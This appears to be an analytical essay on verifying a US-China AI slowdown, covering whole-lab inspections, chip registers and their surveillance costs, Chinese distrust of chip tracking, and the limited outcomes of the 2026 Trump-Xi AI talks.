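AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes starting inspections at once and accepting the loss of secrecy. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything.

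Much of the necessary monitoring already exists. AI companies log the jobs on their chips, and according to AI Frontiers most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could sort jobs by size, use AI agents to look for suspicious ones and question the people who started them. They could then check fine distinctions that are very hard to verify from outside, such as whether a company is letting AI systems do AI research without supervision. They could also confirm that technicians had properly converted a data centre to inference only.

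This would be very strong evidence for the declaration in the earlier example, because a company would struggle to add 11,000 chips to a training run while inspectors were reading its job logs and talking to its engineers.

One objection is that each country would be handing its most valuable technology to its main rival. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already leaking, because staff change jobs, companies publish research and networks can be hacked. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, described a 2025 report that found weaknesses at every new US data centre. But a vulnerable company hasn't necessarily lost everything. Inspectors would see every important file as soon as employees wrote it, while spies get only some files some of the time.

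AI Frontiers also points to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. The comparison leaves out the fact that inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build one, whereas reading a laboratory's code and work logs would teach them how to build its models.

AI companies have been reluctant to grant this much access even in their own countries, as outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly found. Admitting officials from a rival state would be far harder, especially where the same chips are also used for military work.

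Inspectors inside known companies also wouldn't see a project elsewhere. To find one, AI Frontiers relies on production and sales records, satellite images and electricity use, so it faces the same uncertainty about the last few per cent of chips as every other proposal. Whole-lab inspection looks most useful in an emergency, when both governments fear the next model more than losing their secrets. It would also give engineers time to finish methods that reveal less.

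### Is a chip register surveillance?

Several critics of Plan A said that tracking the world's AI chips would create an Orwellian state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds by comparing the rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and submit to inspections, but most other people hardly notice, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Plan A would treat chip factories, large buyers and data centres similarly. The article's author, who contributed to the plan, guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few per cent.

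Ordinary computers would stay outside the register. An H100 costs around $40,000, far more than an ordinary computer, and Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. If production of consumer devices nearly doubled, governments might have to limit production or require chips that can't train AI.

The essay adds that the US export rules of January 2026 already require checks on buyers, their customers and the physical security of the chips, and that these rules drew hardly any public protest. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who doesn't endorse the plan as written, similarly accepts that the controls have real drawbacks but objects to equating them with authoritarian rule.

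This is a convincing defence of a register, which mostly affects a small number of very large companies. It is weaker for other parts of the plan. After 2030, companies could no longer train new models and release the parameters to the public, which the essay concedes is a real loss of freedom. Chips would eventually also carry software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time. Pharmacy inspectors have no comparable power over medicine. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would be safer than letting either government act alone.

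Surveillance is a greater concern when it targets people rather than chips. Employees of AI companies could face interviews, lie detectors and foreign officials reading their messages. These are among the verification measures that would be ready soonest, so an early agreement would intrude more on privacy than a later one with better hardware.

### Distrust in Beijing

China has particular reasons to be wary of chip tracking, as its 2025 rebuke to Nvidia showed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* names compute governance as one of the two main sources of the current US export controls. A proposal to register chips for safety therefore comes from the same ideas that helped produce the controls keeping China from buying the best chips.

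Under the location check described above, Beijing would have to trust Nvidia not to add an off switch or share more than a chip's location. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering in chip production. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral third parties to carry them out.

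American alliances add to the suspicion. Days before the November summit in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including against theft and smuggling. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposes closed, exclusive groupings in AI (VOA, 2026). China would probably object to a chip register run by Washington and its allies for the same reason. A register that listed American chips in equal detail and gave Chinese inspectors equal access would be harder to dismiss, but the United States would have to concede more.

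### What the 2026 talks agreed

The two governments have talked about AI several times this year without getting close to a system for declaring chips or finding undeclared ones. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, and officials were still relying largely on direct contact.

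US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

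TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding, and they still have to decide which operations count as major. Checking compliance would be harder than checking a training run, because a human's role in a military decision leaves no physical evidence comparable to a 36-megawatt power reading.

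The talks produced no commitment to declare chips or training runs, or to admit inspectors. An incident channel differs from advance declarations because a government would use it after something had gone wrong. Bessent said US limits on chips and remote access would stay in place.

Trump gave the main reason in September, when he said the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes". He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." War on the Rocks anticipates this attitude, arguing that mutual warning appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A leader that hopes for a lasting monopoly loses more than it gains by announcing its training runs.

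The United States could do some of the preparation without Chinese consent. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring foreign compute, and that a consortium of government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre. Better records of who buys chips would also help, because inspectors will find it hardest to trace chips that disappear before a register exists.
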